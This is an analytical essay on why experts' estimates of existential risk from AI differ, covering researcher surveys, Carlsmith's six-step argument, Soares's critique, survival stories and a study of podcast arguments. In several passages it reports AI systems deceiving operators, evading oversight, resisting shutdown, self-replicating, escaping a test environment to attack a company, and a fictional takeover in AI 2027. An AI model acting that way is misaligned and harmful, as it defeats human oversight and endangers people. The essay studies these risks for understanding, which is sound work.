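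Some researchers think general intelligence has already arrived. In an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by the news outlet Cybernews, 22.3% said that AI can already handle a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, according to Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. In 2022, the superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and the experts gave 9%.

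### Four rounds of one survey

AI Impacts has run four surveys of researchers who published at leading AI venues, using nearly the same questions each time. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. In each survey, it asked when there would be a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The dates below come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

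| Fielded | Respondents | Even chance of HLMI by | Median risk estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 5% or more |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 5% |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 10% |

Between 2016 and 2023, the date by which researchers expected HLMI came 14 years closer, while their median risk estimate stayed at 5%. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that respondents to the 2016 survey estimated how good or bad the long-run effect of HLMI would be, and that the median chance of an "extremely bad" effect, such as human extinction, was 5%. AI Impacts got the same median for "extremely bad" outcomes in 2023. The 2016 question could not have shown whether capability estimates affect risk estimates, because it took the arrival of HLMI for granted, which sets p₁ to one in Growiec and Prettner's formula. A respondent could bring their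 expected date forward by decades and still give the same answer.

The rise to 10% comes from a different question, about the chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. This question doesn't assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives, so the answers could reflect a change in capability estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% in 2023, and a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% in December 2024.

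The median can double while the mean hardly moves because people answer in round numbers. If 51 of 100 researchers say 5% and 49 say 10%, the median is 5%. If two of the 51 switch to 10%, the median jumps to 10% and the mean rises by 0.1 percentage points. Something like this may have happened between 2023 and 2024. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. In 2024, the share was 51% across three versions of the question. At most about one researcher in eight had moved from below 10% to 10% or more, and perhaps far fewer.

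The question also has no deadline, so moving the HLMI forecast from 2047 to 2042 shouldn't by itself raise anyone's estimate of the chance that AI *ever* causes a catastrophe. It could raise that estimate indirectly by leaving less time to solve the safety problems, a point Portfolio also makes. A respondent who reasoned this way would let a capability estimate influence p₃ and p₄ as well as p₁.

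These figures also don't show that any particular researcher changed their mind. Different people answer each round, AI Impacts widened its invitations from two publication venues to six in 2023, and the response rate fell from 15% that year to 10% in 2024. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, since the companies now publish less at those venues. A bigger problem is that the newest answers date from seven months before AI reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad, so a survey published in September 2026 can't show how researchers reacted to the progress of 2025 and 2026.

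The capability answers have a weakness too, because they depend heavily on how the question is worded. In 2024, AI Impacts asked when every occupation would be fully automatable, and the median date for an even chance was 2098. That was 56 years later than the date for HLMI, which is defined by tasks rather than occupations. The answers are therefore rough measures of what people expect, which makes the link between capability and risk estimates look weaker than it is.

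### Other surveys published in 2026

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses answers collected from 4,260 researchers in June and July 2024. When asked what worried them most about AI, 3% named existential risk, 4% named alignment and control, and 10.6% named malicious use. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly see AI as a normal technology rather than a potential superintelligence.

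They didn't ask for a probability, so their 3% can't be compared with AI Impacts' 10%. A researcher can put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and still worry most about fake news, which is already here. They left probabilities out deliberately because they think asking for them treats researchers as having privileged knowledge of the future and hides how unsure researchers are. AI Impacts has in turn criticised their survey for a 4% response rate, while they report 7.6%. Both figures are right, because 7.6% of those invited started the questionnaire and about 4% ended up in the analysis. AI Impacts' own latest round had a response rate of 8% by the same method it used to get 4%.

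Estimates are much higher among people who work on existential risk. In February 2026, before a small meeting called the Summit on Existential Security, 59 attendees estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25%, with answers from 5% to 95%. Few people who think the risk negligible would attend such a meeting. Respondents also interpreted "disempowerment" differently, and one did not count futures in which human preferences still have a major influence. There is no earlier round to compare with the 25%. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, an older survey of people who work on the subject, noted that its estimates were well above those of AI Impacts' respondents, so recent events did not create the difference between safety specialists and AI researchers in general.

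The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is better suited to measuring change because it surveys the same panel repeatedly. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the median LEAP expert predicts that by 2040 AI will be comparable to a "technology of the century". Portfolio reports that the median expert expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do.

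The average LEAP expert expects 23% of panellists to say, in 2030, that AI most closely matches a "rapid" scenario. This is a forecast of how other people will vote, so an expert certain that rapid progress would not happen could still expect 23% of colleagues to say that it had. The Institute first reported the figure as a plain probability and corrected it after a reader objected, according to the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*. These LEAP results concern capability and its effects on society, so they can't show whether the panel's risk estimates moved.

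Other recent figures aren't clear evidence of rising alarm, because of what the questions asked. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in late 2025, 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes by 2030, but a financial loss of more than $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe. In the Cybernews poll, 30.4% found it very plausible that a self-improving system would be a major risk to humanity within five years, but that figure is a share of respondents, not an estimate of the risk's probability. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, apparently describing the same poll, reports that more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, compared with 34% who preferred a slower pace in AI Impacts' 2024 round. But people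 can come to want a slower pace without changing their estimate of the risk.

Who is surveyed can affect risk estimates more than years of progress do. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience answered a slightly altered version of AI Impacts' extinction question. Their mean estimate was 50.5%, three times the mean among researchers surveyed in 2023.

### Where the best crux of 2023 stands

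In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration on AI risk, a joint project in which people who disagree look for cruxes, which are questions whose answers could change their minds. The best crux they found was whether AI systems would be able to replicate themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation "in the wild" by the end of 2030. That deadline is still four years away.

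Yoshua Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis of existing research that is the closest thing to an official assessment. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the report finds that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control. To do so, they would have to get much better at planning on their own over long periods, hiding what they do, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown.

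Several of those abilities appear in the crux too, but loss of control would require far more capable AI. A program could copy itself to rented servers, earn enough to pay for them and evade attempts to delete it, all without threatening human control of civilisation. A finding that AI can't yet take control from humanity therefore doesn't show how close it is to meeting the crux. Since the report came out in February 2026, AI agents have also broken out of an isolated test environment and attacked an outside company, though escaping from a test still falls well short of surviving in the open while people try to switch the system off.

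A crux can change risk estimates before anyone knows the answer. Suppose someone would put the risk at 30% if the answer were yes and at 5% if it were no. If they think yes is 20% likely, their overall estimate should be 10%. If recent events persuade them that yes is 50% likely, their estimate should rise to 17.5%. Likewise, it should fall as 2030 approaches if no system comes close to making the answer yes.

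### People who revised their views in public

Bengio is the clearest example of someone who changed his mind because of AI's capabilities. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he said in a TED talk that "we" had expected AI to take decades or centuries, but that it might take only a few years. He worries most about agency, meaning systems that act rather than only answer. His reasons therefore include both a shorter forecast and a view of what such systems might do.

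Paul Christiano said in September 2026 that he now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). He had worked on this danger for years, and was announcing a change in how soon he thought it might come, as one would expect of a concerned person who had watched progress speed up.

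It is harder to tell whether Hinton changed his estimate. In September 2026 he agreed with the BBC that a 10% risk within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate". That is a higher yearly risk than his 2024 figure for thirty years implies, if the earlier risk is spread evenly over time. But he was accepting a number put to him, and a change of this size is well within what he regards as guesswork.

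Many other striking statements are single estimates, which show a change only when compared with an earlier estimate from the same person for the same event. In interviews that the nonprofit Palisade Research published in 2026, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about one half. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more, which he called absurdly high, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits that they aren't representative.

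Some sceptics' objections would still stand after a good deal more progress. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, complained in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* (September 2026) that predictions of extinction can't be proved or disproved. More capable models wouldn't make those predictions more precise. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also has a doctorate in microbiology, argued that building a lethal virus depends on getting the sequence, temperature and order of steps right, and that one misplaced piece ruins the whole thing. His objection is partly a capability estimate, but it concerns laboratory work, so an AI system that reliably ran difficult experiments might answer it, while a high score on a mathematics exam would not.

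Press reports are a poor way to find sceptics who have revised their estimates, because a sceptic can raise their estimate tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, and it will still be too low to seem alarming to a reporter.

### Why estimates might not follow progress

Many estimates may never have rested on a forecast of capability. In 2023 AI Impacts looked separately at respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median risk estimate was 5%, the same as for the whole group. This shows, as AI Impacts argues, that people with a special interest in AI risk don't inflate the result. It also suggests that many researchers say 5% to mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out". An estimate like that can stay the same however much AI progresses. Testing this would require surveying the same people again, because a steady median across different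 samples doesn't show whether individuals kept their earlier answers.

The events may also have provided little evidence about the capabilities that matter. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. In the Cybernews poll, 52.4% still thought that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough. Someone who believes this can be wrong about every benchmark in the 2022 tournament and keep a low p₁, because they can misjudge how far current methods will go and still expect them to fall short of AGI. On this reading, risk estimates still differ because people still disagree about what AI will be able to do.

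This defence of the capability explanation is reasonable, but if a sceptic can set aside each surprise as the wrong kind of progress, no result will ever count against the explanation. The defence is convincing only from people who said in advance which achievements would change their minds.

The remaining possibility is that views about capability were never the main reason people disagreed about risk, and for one group the evidence for this is fairly good. Half of the 59 people surveyed before the 2026 summit gave a date between 2031 and 2036 for an even chance of AGI, which the organisers defined as AI that can fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. Nobody gave a date later than 2045. Yet the middle half of their risk estimates for 2100 ran from 14% to 50%. Because all the AGI dates fall more than half a century before 2100, differences between them can't explain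 much of that spread. Those who expected AGI sooner did tend to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was only −0.25, and with 59 people the true figure could be anywhere from about zero to −0.48.

The summit left out people who expect no such system this century, for whom capability is most likely to matter. A correlation can be weak among people who nearly agree about the date but strong across the whole range of opinion, just as height hardly predicts success among professional basketball players but strongly affects who becomes one.

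## The view that the gap lies in what people expect to follow from capability

The people surveyed before the 2026 summit largely agreed about when AGI would arrive, but their risk estimates varied widely, so they must disagree about something other than capability. They may differ over whether such systems will have harmful goals, whether anyone can correct a system that does, how companies and governments will respond, and how fast the world will change.

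Suppose two people are both certain that transformative AI will arrive, so p₁ is 1 in Growiec and Prettner's formula. One puts the chances of takeover, conflicting goals and resistance to correction at 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, which gives a 64% chance of disaster. The other puts them at 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, which gives just under 4%.

### Two forecasts of what happens next

In *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades, because after a method is invented, companies have to build products around it, workers have to learn to use them, and regulators have to allow them where mistakes can kill people. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors because most of the gains came after owners had redesigned the whole factory around them.

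Narayanan and Kapoor think this slowness also protects people. A machine that followed instructions so literally that it became deadly would cause trouble in small jobs long before anyone trusted it with a large one. People also don't have to get a machine's goals exactly right if they can restrict what it can access, monitor it and cut it off. They distinguish intelligence from power, and think society can keep deciding how much power AI systems get.

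*AI 2027* came out in the same month. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors tell the story of a fictional company that uses its AI systems to speed up its own research. Each generation helps to build the next, until the company has a system far better at research than any person. Its staff then find signs that this system has been deceiving them, and the story splits into two endings. In one, the company carries on because it fears losing its lead to China. Later systems win the trust of the government and the military, and in 2030 they kill nearly everyone. In the other, the company shuts the system down and returns to designs whose reasoning people can read, and a small group of humans stays in charge.

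In both endings of AI 2027, the AIs have the same capabilities until the story splits, and a decision by a few frightened people then determines whether humanity survives. Kokotajlo and his co-authors clearly don't think that capability settles the outcome, but they think it leaves very little time for a good decision. Narayanan and Kapoor instead expect years of small failures that people can learn from.

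The two groups have since published a joint statement of what they agree on, but they also differ somewhat in their estimates of capability. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that automated research would produce such a jump in ability, because real-world experiments take time. Whether that doubt is about capability or its consequences depends partly on how "capability" is defined. If it means what a system can do when its makers finish it, the speed of everything afterwards is a consequence, but if it means what AI will be able to do in 2030, much of the dispute between the two groups is about capability.

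Recent events haven't settled the matter, because both groups can explain the same incident. When AI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked an outside company, people found out and no catastrophe followed, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But the agents also got past precautions that experts had designed, as happens in *AI 2027*.

### What podcast guests disagree about

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the source of such disputes in 491 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, released between April 2018 and March 2026. Fridman interviews scientists, executives and writers, often for two or three hours, and many of them talk about AI. The study breaks each guest's argument into a conclusion and the premises behind it, and sorts the premises into five types:

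- A fact describes how things are or were, for example that no complex software has ever stayed free of bugs.
- A forecast describes how things will be, for example that superintelligence will arrive gradually.
- A causal premise connects the two ends of a process, for example that well-behaved AI systems can stop rogue ones.
- A definition fixes what a word covers, such as what counts as a real connection between people.
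- A value judgement calls something good or bad.

DeepSeek's model and Anthropic's Claude each sorted the material separately, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 compared their answers and made the final decision. The models also supplied premises that an argument needed but the guest had not stated, and 76% of the conclusions depended on at least one of these added premises.

The models found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. Koçak and colleagues paired each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one, leaving out pairs from the same speaker, and asked whether one person could hold both. The answer was no for 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs. The models then looked for the premises on which each pair clashed and picked out the root divergences, the clashes that would remain if the speakers settled the others.

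The table shows the average percentage of these root divergences that fall on each type of premise. The expected figures are what the percentages would be if divergences fell on premises at random, so a type that made up a third of all premises would also make up a third of the divergences. The last two columns cover a separate debate about AI companions and human relationships.

| Type of premise | Existential risk | Expected | AI companionship | Expected |
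|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1 | 28.6 | 42.3 | 24.0 |
| Forecast | 25.7 | 10.7 | 10.7 | 12.1 |
| Fact | 19.0 | 38.6 | 6.9 | 34.2 |
| Value | 11.1 | 16.6 | 29.6 | 25.6 |
| Definition | 4.0 | 5.5 | 10.4 | 4.1 |

Guests who disagree about extinction clash mostly over how things work and what will happen. They clash over facts only about half as often as one would expect from how often they cite facts in their arguments, partly because speakers tend to cite facts they expect everyone to accept.

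Each conclusion appears in dozens of the 7,526 pairs, so the pairs are not independent pieces of evidence. Koçak and colleagues allowed for this by repeatedly redrawing the conclusions at random and recalculating. The surplus of causal clashes was between 6 and 17 percentage points, so it is unlikely to be due to a few talkative guests.

The companionship debate is a useful check on the method, because if the models were bad at detecting disagreements over values, they should have missed them there too. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the companion app Replika, told Fridman that 80% of conversations with it make users feel better straight away. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman didn't dispute any such measurement in his own interview. He prefers real human contact and thinks replacing it with machines is undesirable, so the models classed every clash between the two as one of values. Across the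 whole debate, though, the surplus of clashes over values and definitions is too small to be statistically significant, given only 36 optimistic conclusions and 29 pessimistic ones.

To check the models' work, two doctoral students extracted the arguments from thirty summaries of guests' views themselves, then read the models' versions and accepted 196 of 200 without reservation. They had already reviewed an earlier version of the output for the same summaries, so their acceptance rate is weaker evidence of how well the models handle new material. No person systematically checked the steps after extraction, in which the models labeled which arguments conflict, the type of each conflict and which conflicts are roots, and the percentages depend on all of those labels.

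### LeCun against Yampolskiy

The interviews with Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy illustrate this sorting. LeCun argued that superintelligence will arrive through small improvements, starting with systems about as clever as a cat, so engineers can add safeguards as they go. He compared this to the turbojet, which became safe through decades of refinement without a general theory of safety. He expects good AI systems to stop any that go rogue. Yampolskiy compared permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argued that it would require the most complex software ever written to run for a century or more without a bug, while the system rewrites itself and hostile people interfere with it.

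The models found seven disagreements between the two men, three of them root disagreements. The first is about a forecast, whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. The second is about cause and effect, whether good AI systems could undo the damage from bad ones. The third is nominally about fact, whether the long history of people finding countermeasures to new technology applies to a disaster that allows no second attempt. None of the seven is about values, because both men regard extinction as unacceptable.

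Some of this sorting is doubtful. LeCun concludes that the risks are manageable, and Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can guarantee permanent safety. An aircraft engineer could say both about jet engines. The two conclusions conflict only because Yampolskiy adds that a single failure could leave no chance to recover. That premise appears in both the causal root and the factual one, so they look like one disagreement counted twice. The disagreement over the forecast is doubtful too, because a system could improve gradually and still keep rewriting itself indefinitely.

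On this reading, the two men disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. Only the second disagreement is clearly about what follows from capability. The table can't show directly how much of the dispute is about capability, because the five types classify premises by form rather than subject. A forecast, for example, might be about when superintelligence will arrive or how a parliament will behave.

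Koçak and colleagues catalogued arguments on each side of the debate about AI risk. They had AI models group the arguments by the causal story behind them, then sorted the stories by hand under five questions. The catalogue has 216 entries on existential risk, with each argument counted once for every story it supports. Of these, 56 concern how quickly decisive capability could emerge, and 64 concern whether people can engineer a machine's motives and keep control of it. The other 96 concern human misuse, whether AI would protect or replace humanity, and whether precautions are premature. About a quarter of the entries are therefore mainly about capability, though this count is rough because some of the stories in that group also assume that safety work will lag behind.

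### Beliefs about mind inside other premises

None of the five types is specifically for metaphysics, so a belief that machines can't have minds would have to appear under one of them. It would most likely appear in an argument that the catalogue attributes to five optimistic speakers. According to this argument, natural selection made humans want to dominate, but people design AI systems instead of breeding them, so the systems have no motive to harm anyone.

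This could mean that a machine can't want anything, which is Searle's view and a foundational belief, or that engineers won't build machines that behave as if they wanted power, which experience could refute. LeCun evidently means the second. He told Fridman that nobody has much incentive to give AI a drive to dominate. In the same interview he recommended building systems around objectives, such as obeying humans, which he would hardly do if he thought machines couldn't have goals. The models classed his remark about incentives as a fact and found nothing in Yampolskiy's argument that contradicted it, so it appears in none of the seven clashes.

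Other entries seem closer to Searle. Eight speakers said AI systems are tools without a will of their own, so the danger lies in human misuse, and two said predictions of doom ascribe intentions to systems that can't have any. Together with the story about missing drives, these make up 16 of the 101 optimistic entries. Even if a belief about mind lay behind all 16, it would account for only about a sixth of what the optimists said. More of them may hold such a belief, though, because a guest who finds it obvious that machines have no minds may never mention it. A language model that fills in the unstated premise may then supply a claim about behaviour instead, which would leave the belief about mind out of the data.

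In the study by Koçak and colleagues, the models gave each conclusion up to three topic labels, and 35 of those labels were for machine consciousness and moral status. The outputs are available, so anyone could check how many of the conclusions with that label also concern extinction, and which position they support. A better test would be to ask the guests whether they would change their minds about the danger if an AI system reliably resisted being switched off. Someone with LeCun's reasons should say yes, whereas Searle would have said no.

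### Carlsmith's six steps

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) broke his estimate of the risk into six steps, showing how much each premise contributes. He wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety. It concerns systems that make and carry out plans, understand how gaining power would help them, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. He gave each step a probability that assumes the earlier steps have happened, and all six refer to the period up to 2070.

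The table sets his figures beside those of an invented sceptic, Eva.

| Step | Carlsmith | Eva | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 60% | 2% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 70% | 3% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 15% | 24% |
| 4. Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% | 19% |
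| 5. This grows until nearly all humans permanently lose power | 40% | 5% | 51% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 90% | 1% |
| All six | 5.1% | 0.09% | 100% |

Carlsmith's total is 60 times Eva's. Because each total is a product, that ratio is the product of the ratios at the six steps, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. If Carlsmith gives probability cᵢ to step i and Eva gives eᵢ, then

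share of step i = ln(cᵢ / eᵢ) / ln(total for Carlsmith / total for Eva).

At step 5, Carlsmith's figure is eight times Eva's, which accounts for 51% of their sixtyfold gap on a logarithmic scale. Step 1, the plainest estimate of capability, accounts for 2%.

Eva's figures were chosen to produce this result. Another sceptic, Finn, could reach the same total by giving step 1 a probability of 1.1% and using Carlsmith's probabilities for the other steps. Capability would then account for the whole gap between Finn and Carlsmith. Eva and Finn would give the same answer to a survey that asked only for totals, but if a system that met Carlsmith's definition arrived, Finn's estimate would rise to 7.9% and Eva's only to 0.14%.

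It would also raise Carlsmith's estimate to 7.9%, a smaller rise than one might expect. His estimate was low in 2021 mostly because he hoped that people would manage what came after. He expected many smaller failures first, which he calls warning shots, and thought that frightened governments might then recall products or ban whole kinds of system. He mentions nuclear power and human cloning as technologies that people have held back from. He also thought that training hard against visible grabs for power might work quite well. He worried, though, that careful developers might lose ground to careless ones, and that systems might behave well only until misbehaving is to their advantage. By May 2022 he had raised his total to more than 10%.

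Nate Soares of MIRI, a much more worried reader, reviewed the report in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. His figures are for a shorter version of the argument in Carlsmith's appendix, which has three steps: such systems become possible, safe ones are much harder to build, and unsafe ones cause a catastrophe. Carlsmith gives these steps probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to about 5%. Soares gives 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%. The first step accounts for about a tenth of the gap between the two results, the second for 35% and the third for 55%.

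Soares's reasons are nearly all about people. He expects civilisation to respond so incompetently that humanity could fail even if alignment isn't especially hard. He also thinks a useful warning shot requires a system strong enough to do alarming damage but weak enough for people to stop, and that few systems will fall in that range. These two careful readers of the same argument therefore differ mainly in what they expect to follow from capability. They are only two people, and both were already worried enough to write about the subject.

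The shares show where two sets of numbers differ, but not which numbers either person would give up in the face of evidence. They also measure differences in the chance of disaster as ratios, which makes gaps between tiny estimates look large and gaps between high ones look small. Someone who moved from 50% to 99% would only have about doubled their estimate, even though their chance of avoiding disaster would have fallen from 50% to 1%.

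### How a chain of steps can bias the total

Carlsmith warns that his method may push estimates down, because people dislike giving very high probabilities and so each extra step tends to lower the total. Someone who never goes above 90% can't reach more than 53% in six steps, but can reach 73% in three. To reach Soares's 77% in six steps, they would have to average nearly 96% on each.

People also find it hard to properly imagine that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose the world is equally likely to be competent or careless about AI. In a competent world, steps 4 and 5 each have a 10% chance, and in a careless one, 90%. Averaged over the two worlds, each step has a 50% chance, and multiplying these gives 25%. But if step 4 has happened, the world is probably a careless one, and the chance of step 5 rises to 82%. The chance of both steps is therefore 50% times 82%, or 41%.

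A third problem is that disaster could come by a route that isn't on the list, for instance from a system that makes no plans. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for versions of his scenario that don't quite fit the steps.

None of this shows that a single overall guess is better. Carlsmith replies that a short argument can hide how many things have to go wrong, and some events really do require many. His own total varied between about 1% and 10% with his mood, and from about 1% to 40% when he tried low and high figures at every step. Neither range includes LeCun's figure of below 0.01%, so the biases of the method can explain only part of the disagreement.

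Soares has a deeper objection to the framing of a chain like Carlsmith's, in which disaster requires six things to happen and is averted if any one of them doesn't. He thinks survival is the outcome that requires many things to go right. Someone who starts from that view will look for ways a safety plan could fail, and will find many.

### Four ways to survive

The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne ask in *AI Survival Stories* how humanity might come through, and find four main ways:

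1. In a technical plateau, the science proves too hard and AI never becomes powerful enough to destroy us.
2. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research.
3. In the alignment story, extremely powerful AI exists but its goals keep it from destroying us.
4. In the oversight story, some systems do have destructive goals, but people reliably detect them and switch them off.

The four work like slices of Swiss cheese laid on top of one another. Every slice has holes, and disaster gets through only where the holes line up. If s₁ to s₄ are the chances that each slice holds, given that the ones before it have failed, then

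p(doom) = (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)(1 − s₃)(1 − s₄).

If each slice has a 50% chance of holding, the risk is 6.25%. At 10% the risk is 66%, and at 90% it is 0.01%, about as low as LeCun's estimate. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne conclude that anyone who wants to rule out a significant risk must be unreasonably confident in the survival stories. Their definition of doom includes extinction, a drastic fall in population, and a future in which humans can no longer make meaningful choices, and they look ahead a few thousand years.

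They raise a difficulty for each story. Money and talent are pouring into AI, and systems about as clever as people could help to build cleverer ones, which makes a technical plateau unlikely. A ban would need the whole world to agree, and every country has a reason to cheat. Machines may come into conflict with us over scarce resources, or because we plan to control them. Oversight has to become more reliable as the systems become more powerful, but there are limits on how reliable people can make anything.

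A sceptic can put the risk low without being confident in any single story about how we will survive, because moderate confidence in several adds up. Someone who gives the four slices a 60%, 30%, 70% and 60% chance of holding ends up with a risk of about 3%. A weakness of this optimism is that the same causes may damage several slices at once. A race between rival countries would make a ban less likely and would also tempt developers to cut back on oversight. If each slice has an even chance of holding but all four hold or fail together, the risk is 50%, instead of the 6.25% it would be if they were independent.

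Of the four stories, only the technical plateau is an estimate of capability. The other three concern what happens once dangerous AI is possible, and optimists who rely on different stories may agree only on their estimate of the risk. Someone who expects a technical plateau sees little to do. Someone counting on a ban should be ready to use the first serious accident to win support for it, while someone who trusts oversight should be funding better monitoring now.

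Both decompositions multiply together the probabilities of things going wrong, so Soares could object to either. But *AI Survival Stories* asks how we survive, which shifts the burden of explanation to its critics. They have to defend a speculation about what would save us, whereas critics of Carlsmith's chain can attack whichever step looks most speculative.

### Arguments older than the technology

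Some of the numbers in these decompositions may come from a general attitude that people held before they looked at the details. In a chapter of George Eliot's last book, *Impressions of Theophrastus Such* (1879), the narrator fears that machines will learn to repair and reproduce themselves and will crowd out the human race, all without being conscious. The argument is that if a novelist could describe the danger in 1879, people's expectation of it can't come from the workings of modern language models. It must come from something more general, perhaps a feeling that artificial life is cold and that it would be bad for it to replace us.

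The inference is too quick. Leonardo da Vinci drew flying machines without understanding aerodynamics, but the Wright brothers needed to understand it to build one that flew. Eliot's narrator showed that the danger is conceivable, but estimating the risk means judging how likely it is. Someone might reasonably put the risk at 5% based on the old argument and need evidence about real systems to go higher. People in 1879 could also have argued just as easily that machines are only tools and will always obey.

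To go from believing there is a 5% chance that AI will destroy us to believing there is a 95% chance, a person would need evidence that is 361 times as likely if AI will destroy us as if it won't. (The odds have to rise from 1:19 to 19:1, and 19 × 19 = 361.) It is hard to name anything about today's systems that is so one-sided. Evidence that is three times as likely if AI will destroy us would move the same person only to 14%, and would move somebody who began at 50% to 75%. Both would have learned from the evidence, but the gap between them would have grown from 45 percentage points to 61.

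Very high and very low estimates of risk probably depend heavily on what people believed to begin with. Yudkowsky was warning about superintelligence years before modern language models existed. Some people who share his worry readily accept that their estimates rest on their earlier beliefs. They say it is common sense that building minds far cleverer than ours is dangerous, so the details of current systems matter very little. But technical evidence could easily change estimates in the middle of the range, and a worried person may also be waiting for evidence that would lower their estimate.

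Such a starting point needn't be a belief about mind. The narrator of Eliot's chapter fears the machines even though they feel nothing. The starting point could instead be a view about how much trust an abstract argument deserves. Marc Andreessen told Fridman that predictions of AI doom can't be tested and that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof. Yudkowsky, in his own interview, described a specific way an AI system might deceive its operators, find holes in their security and improve itself undetected. The models in the podcast study classified one of the two root divergences between the men as a disagreement about a fact and the other as a disagreement about a causal claim. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that the two men partly disagree about what counts as evidence, and that their five types don't include a separate one for this.

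If many sceptics are like Andreessen here, both decompositions misdescribe them. They can fill in six small probabilities in a survey, but the figures will express their distrust of the exercise.

### Values and company

Values can affect a risk estimate through the definition of a catastrophe, such as whether machine successors would count as survivors. In Carlsmith's chain, values enter at the sixth step, where he is 95% confident that a permanent loss of human power would destroy most of the value of the future. Four optimists in the podcast study looked forward to machines carrying life from Earth to other planets even if biological humans died out. Someone who shared that hope might put the sixth step at 5%, and would then report a total of 0.3% while agreeing with all of Carlsmith's predictions.

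This seems to be uncommon. Only 11% of the root divergences on existential risk concerned values, and Koçak and colleagues found that optimists and pessimists used much the same mixture of premises on any given topic. But speakers leave values unsaid more often than facts, and the models had to infer 42.5% of the values. If guests kept unpopular values to themselves, Fridman and the models would probably have missed them.

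People's friends and colleagues may influence their views more. Carlsmith admits that he mostly discusses AI risk with friends and colleagues who are "heavily selected for being concerned", and that he can't fully correct for this. In the podcast data, guests with technical jobs in industry were less often pessimistic than academics. After controlling for topic, their odds of being pessimistic rather than neutral were less than half those of academics. That figure covers every AI topic the guests discussed, from jobs to deepfakes, so it may not hold for views on extinction.

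Money is an obvious explanation, since people whose salaries depend on AI have a reason to think well of it. But people who already think well of AI are also more likely to take such jobs, and engineers may have learned things about the systems that academics don't know. A record of one podcast can't distinguish these explanations, because most guests appear once or twice and seldom change profession in between. Doing so would require asking the same people for their estimates at each of Carlsmith's steps before and after they changed jobs. If joining an AI company lowered their estimates for steps 3 to 5 but didn't change their estimate for step 1, they would have changed their minds about what follows from capability, but not about capability itself.

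## Whether structured elicitation narrows the disagreement

Structured elicitation is a fixed procedure for asking people for their probabilities and reasons, often over several rounds in which they exchange views and revise their answers. Its organisers may hope to narrow the gap between participants' estimates, to identify what they disagree about, or to give other people a better estimate. A procedure can achieve any of these without the others.

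Suppose Ada puts the risk from AI at 40% and Ben puts it at 2%. They might settle on 21% because they are tired of arguing, without either having learned anything. Or they might discover that most of their disagreement depends on whether AI can run a year-long engineering project alone, but still keep their original estimates.

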